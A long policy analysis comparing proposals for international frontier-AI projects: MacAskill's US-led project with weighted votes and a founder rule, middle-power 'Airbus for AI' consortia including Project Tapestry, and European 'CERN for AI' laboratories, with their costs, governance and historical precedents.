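Votes would be allocated by equity, but only countries could cast them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, in the main text of the proposal, the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions include the choice of developer, limits on the values the developer trains into the model, the release of a model or its weights, and changes to the treaty.

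The founder rule would give the allies real power, because the Five Eyes could not pass a major decision without at least one of the other four founders. The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, a third of a point more than they need, so if they agreed, they could overrule every other country. One reader attributed the 67% to the Five Eyes alone and objected that they could rule the world permanently, but the 15% belongs to all eight of the smaller founders, and the founder rule would stop the Five Eyes anyway.

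MacAskill also attached a draft treaty, and there the founder rule is missing. Two thirds of the votes would be enough. This changes the result because equity that companies buy carries no votes. If other states buy *s* percentage points of the 23% on sale, and the reserved 10% carries votes, the American share of the vote is

52 / (77 + *s*).

| Who has bought the 23% | American share of votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone under the draft treaty? |
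|---|---|---|
| States have bought all of it | 52.0% | No |
| States have bought 5 points | 63.4% | No |
| Companies have bought all of it | 67.5% | Yes |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | Yes |

The United States could therefore change the treaty by itself on the day the project opened. It would lose this power once other states had bought more than one point of equity, though it would then need the support of only one or two friendly governments. The allies would be worse off if the reserved 10% carries no votes, which is possible because the draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. The United States would then start with 52/67 of the votes, or 77.6%, and other states would have to buy more than eleven points to bring it below two thirds. The omission looks like an oversight. Negotiators could easily put the founder rule back, and they would have to, since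 almost all of the allies' power depends on it.

Even with the rule restored, the list of major decisions omits the timing and size of training runs, and the approval of training outside the project above the treaty's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. An American majority could apparently license American companies to do such training, subject to the inspections. The main safeguard is that development would have to follow a safety policy adopted by two thirds of the vote.

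MacAskill wants most of this imbalance. According to Forethought, the core idea of the series is that partners can get most of the benefits of an international project by influencing a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. The bargain has some precedent. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that weighted voting makes it easier to attract powerful states, and that the International Seabed Authority, which was set up to govern deep-sea mining and does not use weighted voting, failed to get the United States to join. The overview also associates weighted voting with lower compliance and a greater risk that strong members exploit weak ones.

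### Would allies prevent a dictatorship?

MacAskill's main reason for wanting partners is that a government with sole control of superintelligence might become a dictatorship. In an interview recorded in February 2026, he told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all five turning authoritarian would be one in 100,000.

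This calculation is less reassuring because the five countries would not have equal power. In MacAskill's project the United States would have a majority of the votes and half the computing capacity, so the main worry is that the American government alone turns authoritarian. Adding allies would leave the chance of that at 10% unless their presence changed how Americans behave, which MacAskill argues it would. Countries that wrote the model's rules together would each want to prevent it from helping a leader seize power in any of them, and a would-be dictator in Washington would then lose the most useful source of help.

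The allies would also need a way to stop the United States from taking over the data centres. MacAskill proposes kill switches that every founder could use and encrypted weights split among the founders. But he admits in the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might not accept the switches. If it refused them, his plan would differ much less from a US-only project.

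Wiblin reported that some people on Twitter had called the plan dystopian because it would put the United States in charge and eliminate the competition. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about such projects. But he thinks that if governments do create one, the alternative would probably have been a US-only project, which would be worse. That is a reasonable defence if the US government is about to nationalise AI development. It is much weaker while several companies are still competing, because the project would then concentrate power that is currently more dispersed. Another reader answered that companies may not keep power dispersed for long, since one could pull far ahead, and that their chief executives may have more in common with one another than the leaders of several countries do.

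MacAskill has become less confident in the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems safe. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. He describes the specifics as almost certainly wrong and does not plan to continue the work. He published it in case a sudden crisis makes politicians want an international project and they need a design quickly.

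### Why Washington might agree

The first inducement MacAskill offers is that others would share the cost. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the project had to raise that sum and the countries receiving the reserved 10% paid nothing, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the eight other founders $167 billion and the buyers of the remaining equity $256 billion. The allied governments would cover about a sixth of the total, which is useful but hardly decisive.

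Recruiting talent and securing chips are better reasons to form a coalition. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help build a system that left their countries powerless, and some Americans might be unwilling to work for a purely national project, especially under an unpopular president. Membership could also commit the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to supplying the project first and to refusing sales to countries that broke its rules. Guaranteed orders would give manufacturers more reason to expand their factories.

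MacAskill also considers threats the allies could make, including withholding chipmaking equipment or selling it to China, closing their markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on it, and starting a rival project. The most extreme threats he mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by agreeing.

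A chip embargo is the most serious of these threats, but it works slowly. It would stop the United States from getting new chips but leave it the ones it already has, so the threat weakens once American companies own enough to reach AGI. Selling to China would frighten American leaders more, but it would also help a country that most of the allies fear. The allies would have to act before they were sure AGI was coming, and accept heavy losses in trade and security. MacAskill expects governments to take such risks only if they believe an intelligence explosion is near, and he thinks it more likely that American leaders will regard AI as another invention on the scale of electricity.

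The proposal had little support in American policy in 2026. The Commerce Department's suspension of foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 in June gave allies a strong reason to want a vote, but it also showed that Washington could restrict a frontier model without asking them. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). A treaty banning private frontier training would go much further than regulation. The three main bills in Congress that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, which is closer to the regulated private development that MacAskill hopes to improve on.

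The United States also does not yet need allied money. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) lists 2026 spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion, more than four times what the eight allies would contribute to the trillion-dollar project. The chip argument is stronger, because private capital cannot remove the dependence on ASML and TSMC in the short term. But Washington can try to secure those supplies through ordinary trade deals and export controls, without giving anyone a vote on its models.

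Foreigners could also gain a stake without a treaty. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, which *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* compares with the Intelsat plan, they would buy shares in the AI companies. This would require much less of Washington and the companies, but the allies would have only shareholders' rights in firms that the US government could still regulate or seize.

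MacAskill does not expect the United States to start the process unprompted. He wants campaigners to make the case there while a small group of other democracies forms a coalition to bargain together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. In the 1960s the Europeans had no rival system to fall back on, and they got a minority vote and a promise to renegotiate. A coalition that could build a frontier model without American help would be in a much better position to insist on the founder rule.

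## An "Airbus for AI" owned by middle powers

Several groups have proposed that middle powers build frontier AI together, without the United States or China. They call the idea an "Airbus for AI", after the planemaker that French and West German companies founded in 1970 to compete with Boeing. The member countries would own the developer outright instead of asking the US government for a minority vote.

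Leaving out the two leading AI powers simplifies the negotiations. MAGIC would require both to stop their own companies, and the Intelsat plan would require the United States to share control of an industry it already dominates. A group of middle powers could start as soon as its own members agreed. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the group's model could be useful without being the best in the world, because countries that can build such systems have more say over international AI rules. They also think a partnership would share its technology more widely than a single country would, since members with different interests would seldom all agree to withhold it.

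Proponents also hope that a responsible public project would attract scarce researchers, which would push private companies to behave better. But it might just as easily make those companies speed up their work.

### How Airbus worked

In the 1960s Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed dominated the market for large airliners, while European manufacturers built good aircraft in small numbers. Britain, France and West Germany agreed in September 1967 to develop a wide-bodied airliner, the A300. Britain pulled out in 1969, worried about the cost of Concorde and hoping to build its own rival plane. The British company Hawker Siddeley stayed as a subcontractor and made the wings.

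On 18 December 1970, France's Aérospatiale and a German consortium called Deutsche Airbus formed Airbus Industrie. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French type of partnership that lets independent companies run a business together without merging. Spain's CASA soon joined with 4.2%, which left the other two with 47.9% each. The partners kept their own factories, and each built part of the aircraft. The French built the cockpit and assembled the planes in Toulouse, the Germans made most of the fuselage, and the Spanish made the tailplane. Airbus Industrie coordinated the engineering and sold the planes. According to *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*, it was the first successful international programme in which no industrial partner had dominant power.

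The partnership was also hard to end. On Concorde, nothing could happen unless all the partners agreed, whereas at Airbus "they all had to be unanimous to stop us", according to an official quoted in *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*.

European governments paid for much of the development of Airbus aircraft through launch aid. They lent the partners money to develop a new aircraft and recovered it through a levy on each one sold, so they lost most of the loan if few sold. The United States challenged the aid at the World Trade Organization in 2004, and the WTO found that much of it was an unlawful subsidy. Air France and Lufthansa, whose governments were backing the project, placed many of the early orders.

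Even so, Airbus took a long time to succeed. The A300 entered service in May 1974, and six months later airlines had placed only 19 firm orders. Between December 1975 and May 1977 they placed none, and finished planes stood unsold in Toulouse. Airbus broke through when it let the American carrier Eastern Air Lines try four A300s, and in April 1978 Eastern ordered 23. Britain rejoined the following year with a 20% share. Airbus became a serious rival to Boeing only in the late 1980s, with the A320, and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

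The partnership had a flaw that an AI consortium could easily repeat. Each company owned part of Airbus and also supplied it, so it had good reason to hide its costs and charge as much as possible for its parts. In 2001 the owners replaced the partnership with an ordinary company.

### What carries over to AI

The history of the early Airbus group quotes the economist François Chesnais on the conditions that favour such partnerships. The industry is strategically important, a few large firms dominate it, new entrants must invest enormous sums and wait many years to earn them back, and the partners can divide the product into parts. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. It also needs enormous investment, but a developer cannot wait years to earn it back.

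The A300 survived four bad years because it was still a good aircraft in 1978, but an AI model would be obsolete after that long. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a competitor could match the model after four years with about 1/1,300 of the computation. Launch aid would then be a poor investment, because a government would have to recover its loan within a year or two of each release.

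AI is also harder to divide up. A British factory can build a wing and send it to Toulouse, but no country can make a tenth of a model's weights by itself, because pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produces them as a single set. Members could instead divide the work by stage, with some countries pre-training the model and others testing it, adapting it or running it for users. The countries that did the pre-training would have by far the most important job, and the others would depend on them.

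*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Public AI Network, discusses further differences. Planemakers sold to a few airlines, many of them close to their governments, so European states could guarantee buyers for the first Airbuses. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people, so governments can do much less to guarantee demand. Unlike Airbus, however, an AI consortium could start from models that others have published, although its customers could use those models too.

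### Three proposals

Tan and colleagues propose joining existing laboratories. Each country would nominate a "national entity", which could be a company such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership. These entities would form a Public AI Company that pre-trains base models, shares computing capacity and expertise, and sells one product under one brand. Each national entity would then adapt the shared model to its own language and culture and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the national entities to flag-carrier airlines, which buy the same aircraft but run separate services.

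The company would start with ten people from two laboratories, who Tan and colleagues think could build a first product in three months using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing. Building it would test whether the laboratories can work together and whether anybody wants the product. Larger training runs would come later. The brief describes open-source developers as important allies but does not commit the company to publishing its own models.

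Tan and colleagues worry that politics could ruin the project. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing scheme that suffered from infighting, and the bankrupt Swedish battery maker Northvolt. To prevent this, they would set no permanent national quotas for the work, fix milestones in advance, and close the company in an orderly way if it missed them. These terms are stricter than those Airbus faced, and Airbus would probably have failed such a test in 1977.

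Abecassis and colleagues propose something larger and leave most of the details to the founders. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, because they think researchers have to work close together in large numbers to reach the frontier. Some countries would therefore fund laboratories abroad. Members could contribute in kind as well as in money, and their rights to license the models could be equal or depend on what each contributed. The partnership would have full founding members and looser research partners, and the founders could keep the research partners away from sensitive work. Governments would oversee the partnership but leave daily decisions to its directors.

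The 29 co-authors also suggest that the partnership compete differently from American companies, because it could not match their spending. It would fund many small experiments and a few large training runs, and concentrate on making models reliable enough for hospitals, banks and governments. One co-author, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, already runs LawZero, a nonprofit looking for safer ways to build AI.

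Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks betting on a cheaper method is far too risky for a project that countries would depend on. If such a method exists, he argues, the American companies will probably find it first, because they have the most chips and talent. He would copy those companies' methods and structure as closely as possible, which he guesses would cost $500 billion over four years.

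Leicht proposes the European Union, Canada and Australia as founding members. He would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join but doubts they would reliably stay, because they depend on the United States for security and Washington could offer any of them a good deal to leave. They could join later at a higher price. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights.

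The developer would be a company with powerful founders and offices in several cities. It would take over the best teams from firms such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere but not keep the firms intact, because Leicht thinks leading researchers regard these firms as failures. Each government would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank, with expert staff, to deal with the company and keep other officials out of its work. Governments would pay most of the early costs and own the company in return. They could sell some of their shares later, but a country that left early would lose the money it had put in.

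Leicht calls this an Airbus model. The comparison is a little loose, because European governments mostly lent money to Airbus and owned parts of it only through state companies such as Aérospatiale. But Britain left the project in 1969, and a rule that makes leaving expensive might have kept it in.

| | Tan and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | Two to four laboratories | Not named; founders plus looser partners | EU, Canada and Australia |
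| Structure | National laboratories with one shared product | A few core facilities under independent directors | A single company owned mainly by governments |
| First goal | A product based on existing open models | A model at or near the frontier | A frontier model within about two years |
| If it stays behind the frontier | Close it if it misses its milestones | Keep the talent, data and infrastructure | The project has failed |

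### Do the alternatives fail?

Abecassis and colleagues argue for a partnership by ruling out the alternatives. They argue that a middle power that imports closed models, adopts open ones or backs a national company will be behind the frontier, dependent on foreigners or short of money.

Abecassis and colleagues adapted this comparison from a table by Tan and colleagues, which rates international research consortia, including proposals for a "CERN for AI", as uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives and little access to capital. The adapted table omits these consortia and adds a multinational partnership, which gets top marks. The partnership would be more commercial than a research consortium, but it could suffer from the same problems.

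**Importing closed models.** Abecassis and colleagues write that buyers get models several months behind the best and that a foreign government can restrict their access. The delay matters less than it seems, since American customers also wait for companies to release their newest models. The risk of restriction is real. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. According to Leicht, officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Being a good ally would therefore not have helped. But a country can protect itself against a short interruption with a weaker model run on its own computers, which costs far less than building a frontier model.

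**Adopting open models.** Abecassis and colleagues say in one place that open models lag closed ones by more than six months, and in another that the lag is three months for certain abilities. The size of the gap matters because a partnership whose own model was six months behind the best closed models would have spent billions to match something its members could download. Abecassis and colleagues also note that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses, but this is a weaker objection because other open models have far more permissive licences. A better reason not to rely on open models is that their developers could stop publishing them. By late 2026 the best ones were Chinese, so a country that used them to avoid depending on the United States would depend on Chinese companies for its next model.

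When middle powers each back their own national companies, the projects duplicate one another's work, and none has enough money. Tan and colleagues report that in mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market. Foreign companies may also buy the national companies that succeed. The American chipmaker AMD, for example, bought the Finnish AI company Silo, which had trained models on publicly funded supercomputers.

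Abecassis and colleagues cite Mistral and China's DeepSeek as evidence that a partnership could get close to the frontier without matching American spending, but both are single companies, which weakens the argument. If good ideas can make up for a smaller budget, they can do so for a national company too, and several governments could buy shares in one without creating a new international body. The case for the partnership must then rest on shared control or on how much money is needed.

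Abecassis and colleagues also argue that AI tends towards monopoly, because developing a model is expensive and serving another customer is cheap. The leaders earn more, spend more on research and move further ahead. The paper uses this to argue that following behind the leaders will become harder, but the same reasoning applies to the proposed partnership, which would start late and with few customers. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership would not need to make a profit, but governments would then have to subsidise it for as long as they wanted to keep up.

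A government can also combine these options, for example by buying the best American model for most purposes, keeping an open model in reserve and funding some research of its own. Supporters of a partnership need to show that adding it to such a mixture is worth the cost.

### The 87 researchers

Abecassis and colleagues write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and that middle powers could "call home" a large share of them. This is their response to the objection that the talent is all in America.

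Abecassis and colleagues got this figure by taking the 100 most-cited people who list machine learning as a field on Google Scholar, as of 25 October 2025, and counting everyone who met either condition. A French scientist who has spent fifteen years at a company in California would count, and so would an American professor in Toronto. The other 13 come from the United States or China and also work in one of the two. Abecassis and colleagues do not report how many of the 87 qualify only because of where they come from, which is the group a partnership would have to persuade to move.

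The count also covers every country except two, so it includes Indian and Russian researchers whether or not India or Russia would join. Citations build up over a career, so the list favours senior scientists with famous papers over the engineers who train frontier models. Many of those engineers publish little because their employers keep the methods secret.

The figure shows that the leading countries depend heavily on people from elsewhere. Some of them might leave for a good enough offer, but the figure doesn't measure how many would. Leicht estimates that the project would need about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. He wants most of them to come from the leading American laboratories, because they would bring unpublished techniques with them. He expects those laboratories to share less with their own employees over time, so a partnership that spent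 three years negotiating its treaty might recruit people who knew much less.

### Is second place worth having?

The proposals disagree most about what would happen if the consortium never reached the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment would still have some value, since members would have better researchers, data and computing infrastructure. But they accept that only a competitive model would make members much less vulnerable.

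Leicht thinks a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, would not solve the problem. If the United States restricts access to its best models because they are powerful and dangerous, followers can no longer study those models or train on their answers, and they fall further behind when they are most needed. If the United States keeps selling its best models, Leicht sees little reason to pay for a worse one. He adds that AI systems now do much of the work inside AI laboratories, so a developer with weaker systems also does slower research.

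The dilemma leaves out the situation countries faced in 2026, when the best models were usually on sale but occasionally unavailable. If they lost access, most hospitals and ministries could keep working with a model six months behind, though with some inconvenience. Having such a model would also give a government something to bargain with when a supplier raised prices or changed its terms. Leicht grants that followers have some of these benefits and would encourage them where ordinary economic policy can do so. His argument is much stronger for military uses, where a six-month lag might decide who wins.

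He expects his own project to trail at first too, with its first model a few months behind the frontier. He thinks it would need to rent American AI systems to write its code until its own were good enough. During those years it would be vulnerable to the kind of cut-off it was meant to protect against.

Leicht lets readers take *The Moonshot* as either a plan or a demonstration that the idea is absurd. He does not expect governments to carry out the plan and would rather they managed their dependence on American AI through access deals and investment.

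### Starting without a treaty

Project Tapestry is trying to build a shared model without waiting for governments to agree. It belongs to the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations in which IBM has a leading role. About 30 researchers and technical leaders planned the project in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026, according to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of machine learning who left Meta to found AMI Labs, is the Alliance's chief science adviser.

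The design starts with a shared base model. Each participant downloads it, continues training it on data that never leaves the participant's computers, and sends back the changes to the weights. A central team reviews these changes, merges the useful ones into the base and sends out a new version, and the cycle repeats. Participants own the versions they adapt for themselves. The project's chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should be able to take a model away from a participant because of a change in business strategy. He wants the technical design, rather than a contract, to guarantee this. The design protects the copy a participant already has, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will keep improving the base.

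In June the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen, India's publicly funded AI developer, would lead India's part in the project. Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the Vietnamese technology company FPT are also involved.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, completed on 1 September. BharatGen and Monash University in Australia took part, and four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together by exchanging only weights. When one site dropped out, the others carried on. But the sites had to merge their work often, because halving the number of merges, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished early and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.

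This is a problem for a consortium of unequal members, because the best-equipped country finishes first and gains little from the others, even though it is the member they most need help from. The experiment was small, and better scheduling might fix the problem, but for now the result supports the plan of Abecassis and colleagues to put the main work in a few large facilities.

The Alliance had hoped that further training on material from a particular culture would make a model reflect that culture. In a second test, this training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but made no significant difference to its behaviour in open-ended conversations. This matters for the business case because local adaptation is much of what Tapestry offers to countries that could otherwise download an open model for free.

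Tapestry also differs from an Airbus for AI in who takes part. One of the sites was in Virginia. Staff from the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD attended the Paris workshop, as did a researcher from the team behind the Chinese GLM models. The Alliance, the project's central organisation, has applied for tax-exempt status in the United States, so American law would apply to it. Countries that want protection from the US government may find that uncomfortable, even if they keep their own copies of the model.

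At the end of November 2026, the Alliance was still working on the next stage, which involves more sites with different amounts of computing capacity. It planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of the year. A frontier-scale effort could follow from the summer of 2027, but only if the project finds enough computing capacity, data and money, which a group of governments would be best placed to supply.

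## A "CERN for AI" for shared research

European scientists who call for a "CERN for AI" mostly want a public laboratory for shared research, unlike an Airbus for AI, which would have to sell its models to survive. Others use the name for quite different institutions, including a closed project to build superintelligence.

### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, by treaty in 1954. Many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could match the superpowers' research alone. The members pooled their money to build accelerators, which collide particles at high speed so that physicists can study the debris. The biggest, the Large Hadron Collider, runs through a 27-kilometre ring tunnel and cost several billion Swiss francs. Physicists used it in 2012 to find the Higgs boson, a particle theorists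 had predicted in 1964.

CERN's convention scales each member's payment to its national income, up to a quarter of the total. Germany pays about a fifth and Bulgaria less than 1%, but each has one vote on the governing council. Under the convention, CERN does only fundamental research, has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

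Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, attribute CERN's success to six features. It is based on a treaty. It takes only public money and answers to no single company or government. Each member appoints both a scientific and a political delegate. Its funding lasts beyond election cycles, its work happens in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back home. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) notes that members commit for at least seven years and may then withdraw. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

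CERN also receives a large hidden subsidy from the outside universities and institutes that employ most of the physicists who use its machines. It gets the help of thousands of specialists without paying their salaries.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Hoos and Irgens lead the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (formerly abbreviated as CLAIRE, now as CAIRNE). Rüland writes in *How to lobby for large international science projects* that the confederation's founders began campaigning for a CERN for AI in 2017 because they thought European AI research was fragmented and short of hardware. They want a central hub with a network of research centres around it. CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* describes the hub's facilities as "Google-scale".

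The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses "CERN for AI" to mean a laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and help European industry profit from it. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, its researchers Reddel and Pataki complain that earlier proposals dealt only with the use of AI in science and academia. This is a little unfair to CAIRNE, which by 2023 also wanted European alternatives to ChatGPT.

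The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, one of several plans listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. Their institute would give scientists in all fields computing power, data and AI tools. A biologist could use it to study proteins, for example, without the institute having to develop better chatbots. A manifesto that researchers presented in Bologna calls for an even smaller, lean centre for theory and applications. Il Sole 24 Ore names Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the mathematician Cédric Villani among the signatories.

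In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses "CERN for AI" to mean something much closer to MAGIC. Companies and countries would merge their frontier work into one civilian project. They would first build data centres secure enough to resist the most capable spies, then work out how to make AI safe, and only then take it "well beyond human levels of intelligence". They would share smaller models, distilled from the best one, with the rest of the world. The project would rely on a large lead over outsiders, whereas MAGIC would forbid them to compete. Brundage admits that the phrase covers many possible designs and is not sure he wants to keep using it.

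In its strategy for 2026–2030, CERN itself treats AI as a tool for particle physics, and its October 2026 agreement with Mistral concerns a physics model.

The vagueness of "CERN for AI" has helped the campaign, since almost everybody admires CERN, but it also lets politicians claim they have delivered one. The European Commission has described its planned AI gigafactories and a set of research grants as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens answer that supercomputers scattered across Europe and a few years of grants have none of the features that made CERN work. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful about RAISE, the EU's pilot scheme for AI in science. *RAISE the bar*, a paper from the centre, treats the scheme as a possible first piece of the centre's own design.

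### Two detailed plans

The table compares CAIRNE's plan with the one by Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations. The budget in CAIRNE's plan dates from its 2023 "moonshot" proposal with the robotics association euRobotics, and the legal design comes from later writing by Hoos and Irgens.

| | CAIRNE | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Research on all aspects of AI; trustworthy European alternatives to foreign generative AI by 2030 | The science of trustworthy general-purpose AI, and uses that benefit society |
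| Members | EU states and like-minded countries | The EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Britain, Switzerland and Canada |
| Budget | €100 billion over six years | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
| Legal form | A treaty organisation, like CERN | An EU "Joint Undertaking" |
| Governing body | A scientific and a political delegate from each state | One political representative from each state, with votes partly weighted by investment |
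| Openness | Public ownership; research that stops short of commercial products | Publishes models by default; licenses or hosts dangerous ones |

The funding CAIRNE has sought has grown greatly. In an early outline, CLAIRE asked for about ten times the budget of an EU Flagship, a type of research programme that cost about €1 billion over ten years. That would have been roughly €1 billion a year, close to what CERN spends. AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI “moonshot” proposal* (2023) describes a 2023 proposal that works out at nearly €17 billion a year, all of it public money.

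The goal changed along with the price. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* promises "pre-competitive" research and development, which stops before companies turn the results into rival products. It's hard to see how a centre could stop there and still give Europeans a working alternative to ChatGPT within seven years. Someone would have to run and maintain the service, and CERN has never had to do anything like that for the public.

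The Centre for Future Generations explains its budget in much more detail. In 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, estimated that a laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to keep up with the leading companies in 2026. They put the total cost at €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for the chips and €5 billion to connect them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical equipment
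- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 each a year
- €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs

Petropoulos and colleagues model the laboratory's research structure on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would spend three months defending an idea before a panel of experts. If the panel and the management approved it, the directors would get five to seven years and wide freedom to hire people and award grants. Most would coordinate teams at universities and companies around Europe. Directors working on sensitive subjects, or on the largest models, would have teams inside the laboratory, often in secure buildings.

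The member states' board would choose the executive director and decide on the release of important models, with advice from independent experts. It would stay out of daily management, and companies would have no vote. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments would otherwise steer money towards their own industries.

Petropoulos and colleagues disagree with CAIRNE most sharply over whether to found the institution by treaty. Hoos and Irgens, of CAIRNE, think CERN's treaty gave it independence and a steady income. Petropoulos and colleagues think negotiating a treaty would take too long, and prefer a Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body that the EU can create under its existing treaties. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

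EuroHPC is a mixed precedent, though. In 2023 it recruited only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36, and it blamed a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues say EuroHPC made hiring harder by adopting restrictive employment rules that the law didn't require. They may be right, but a laboratory that needs 3,000 people would rely on member governments to waive rules they have usually chosen to keep.

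### The case for a public laboratory

Juijn and colleagues argue that AI companies copy one another because a company under pressure to release its next product has little reason to gamble on a method that may take years to work. The leading developers therefore mostly use similar methods, which may all fail to produce trustworthy AI. A public laboratory could run three to ten programmes on approaches that others neglect. Some researchers might design systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, or combine neural networks with formal logic. Others would work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept about nine in ten programmes failing, and reserve at least a quarter of the spending on staff and computing for basic research.

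The examples don't fully support the claim that this research is neglected. Juijn and colleagues illustrate interpretability with an Anthropic experiment and logical reasoning with a Google DeepMind system. They also mention that ARIA, a British research agency, had put £59 million into AI with provable limits, which suggests that one country can fund such work without a consortium. The argument is stronger for experiments that need a very large model. University researchers can rarely afford these, and the companies that can afford them decide which ones to run.

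Juijn and colleagues also want the laboratory to have a unit that studies the dangers of other developers' models. Companies would report incidents to the unit, which would be independent of regulators so that companies had less reason to fear the consequences of reporting. It could gather evidence on when publishing a model's weights becomes too dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests companies' models without building a frontier model of its own, so this work doesn't require a CERN for AI. If the laboratory earned money from licences, the unit would also be judging the laboratory's competitors. CAIRNE's insistence on public funding deals with that conflict of interest better than the Centre for Future Generations' mixture of public and private money.

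Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe go on to work there, while more than 13% move to the United States. These figures don't measure the researchers' ability, and Juijn and colleagues suspect that Europe keeps a smaller share of the very best. They think large computers would attract these people, since many academics have joined companies to test their ideas on big models. Under CLAIRE's early plan, scientists would keep their posts at home and spend part of their time at the hub, as they do at CERN. This would spread the benefit among member countries and stop the hub from draining talent from the smaller ones.

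### Where the comparison with CERN fails

CERN's discoveries, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, have no direct commercial or military use, so its members lose nothing and risk little harm when other countries read about them. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, but Russian physicists can still read its papers.

A frontier model is useful as soon as someone has its weights. Even if the laboratory promised to do no military work, as CERN does, an army could download its published models and retrain them, so the ban would restrict only the laboratory's own staff. Member states would also find equal votes harder to accept than they do at CERN. Germany can accept being outvoted by Bulgaria on the design of a collider, but it might not accept being outvoted on the release of a model that finds weaknesses in its power grid.

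CERN also competed only with other public laboratories, never with private companies. Since the Large Hadron Collider overtook the American Tevatron in late 2009, physicists who want to work at the highest energies have had to use CERN's machine. AI researchers, by contrast, can choose between several companies that pay very well and have more chips than the proposed laboratory would have.

Juijn and colleagues reply that the laboratory shouldn't try to beat American companies at their own methods. Petropoulos and colleagues, like Abecassis and colleagues, point to DeepSeek's success with modest resources. But Juijn and colleagues also say that the laboratory needs computers on the scale of the leading companies' to attract good staff and turn its ideas into competitive models. Even with different methods, it would therefore still have to compete for chips.

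Those chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues give AI chips an average life of four years, whereas the Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2008 and physicists expect to use an upgraded version into the 2040s. Replacing the laboratory's superchips every four years, at the 2024 price, would cost €3.25 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget.

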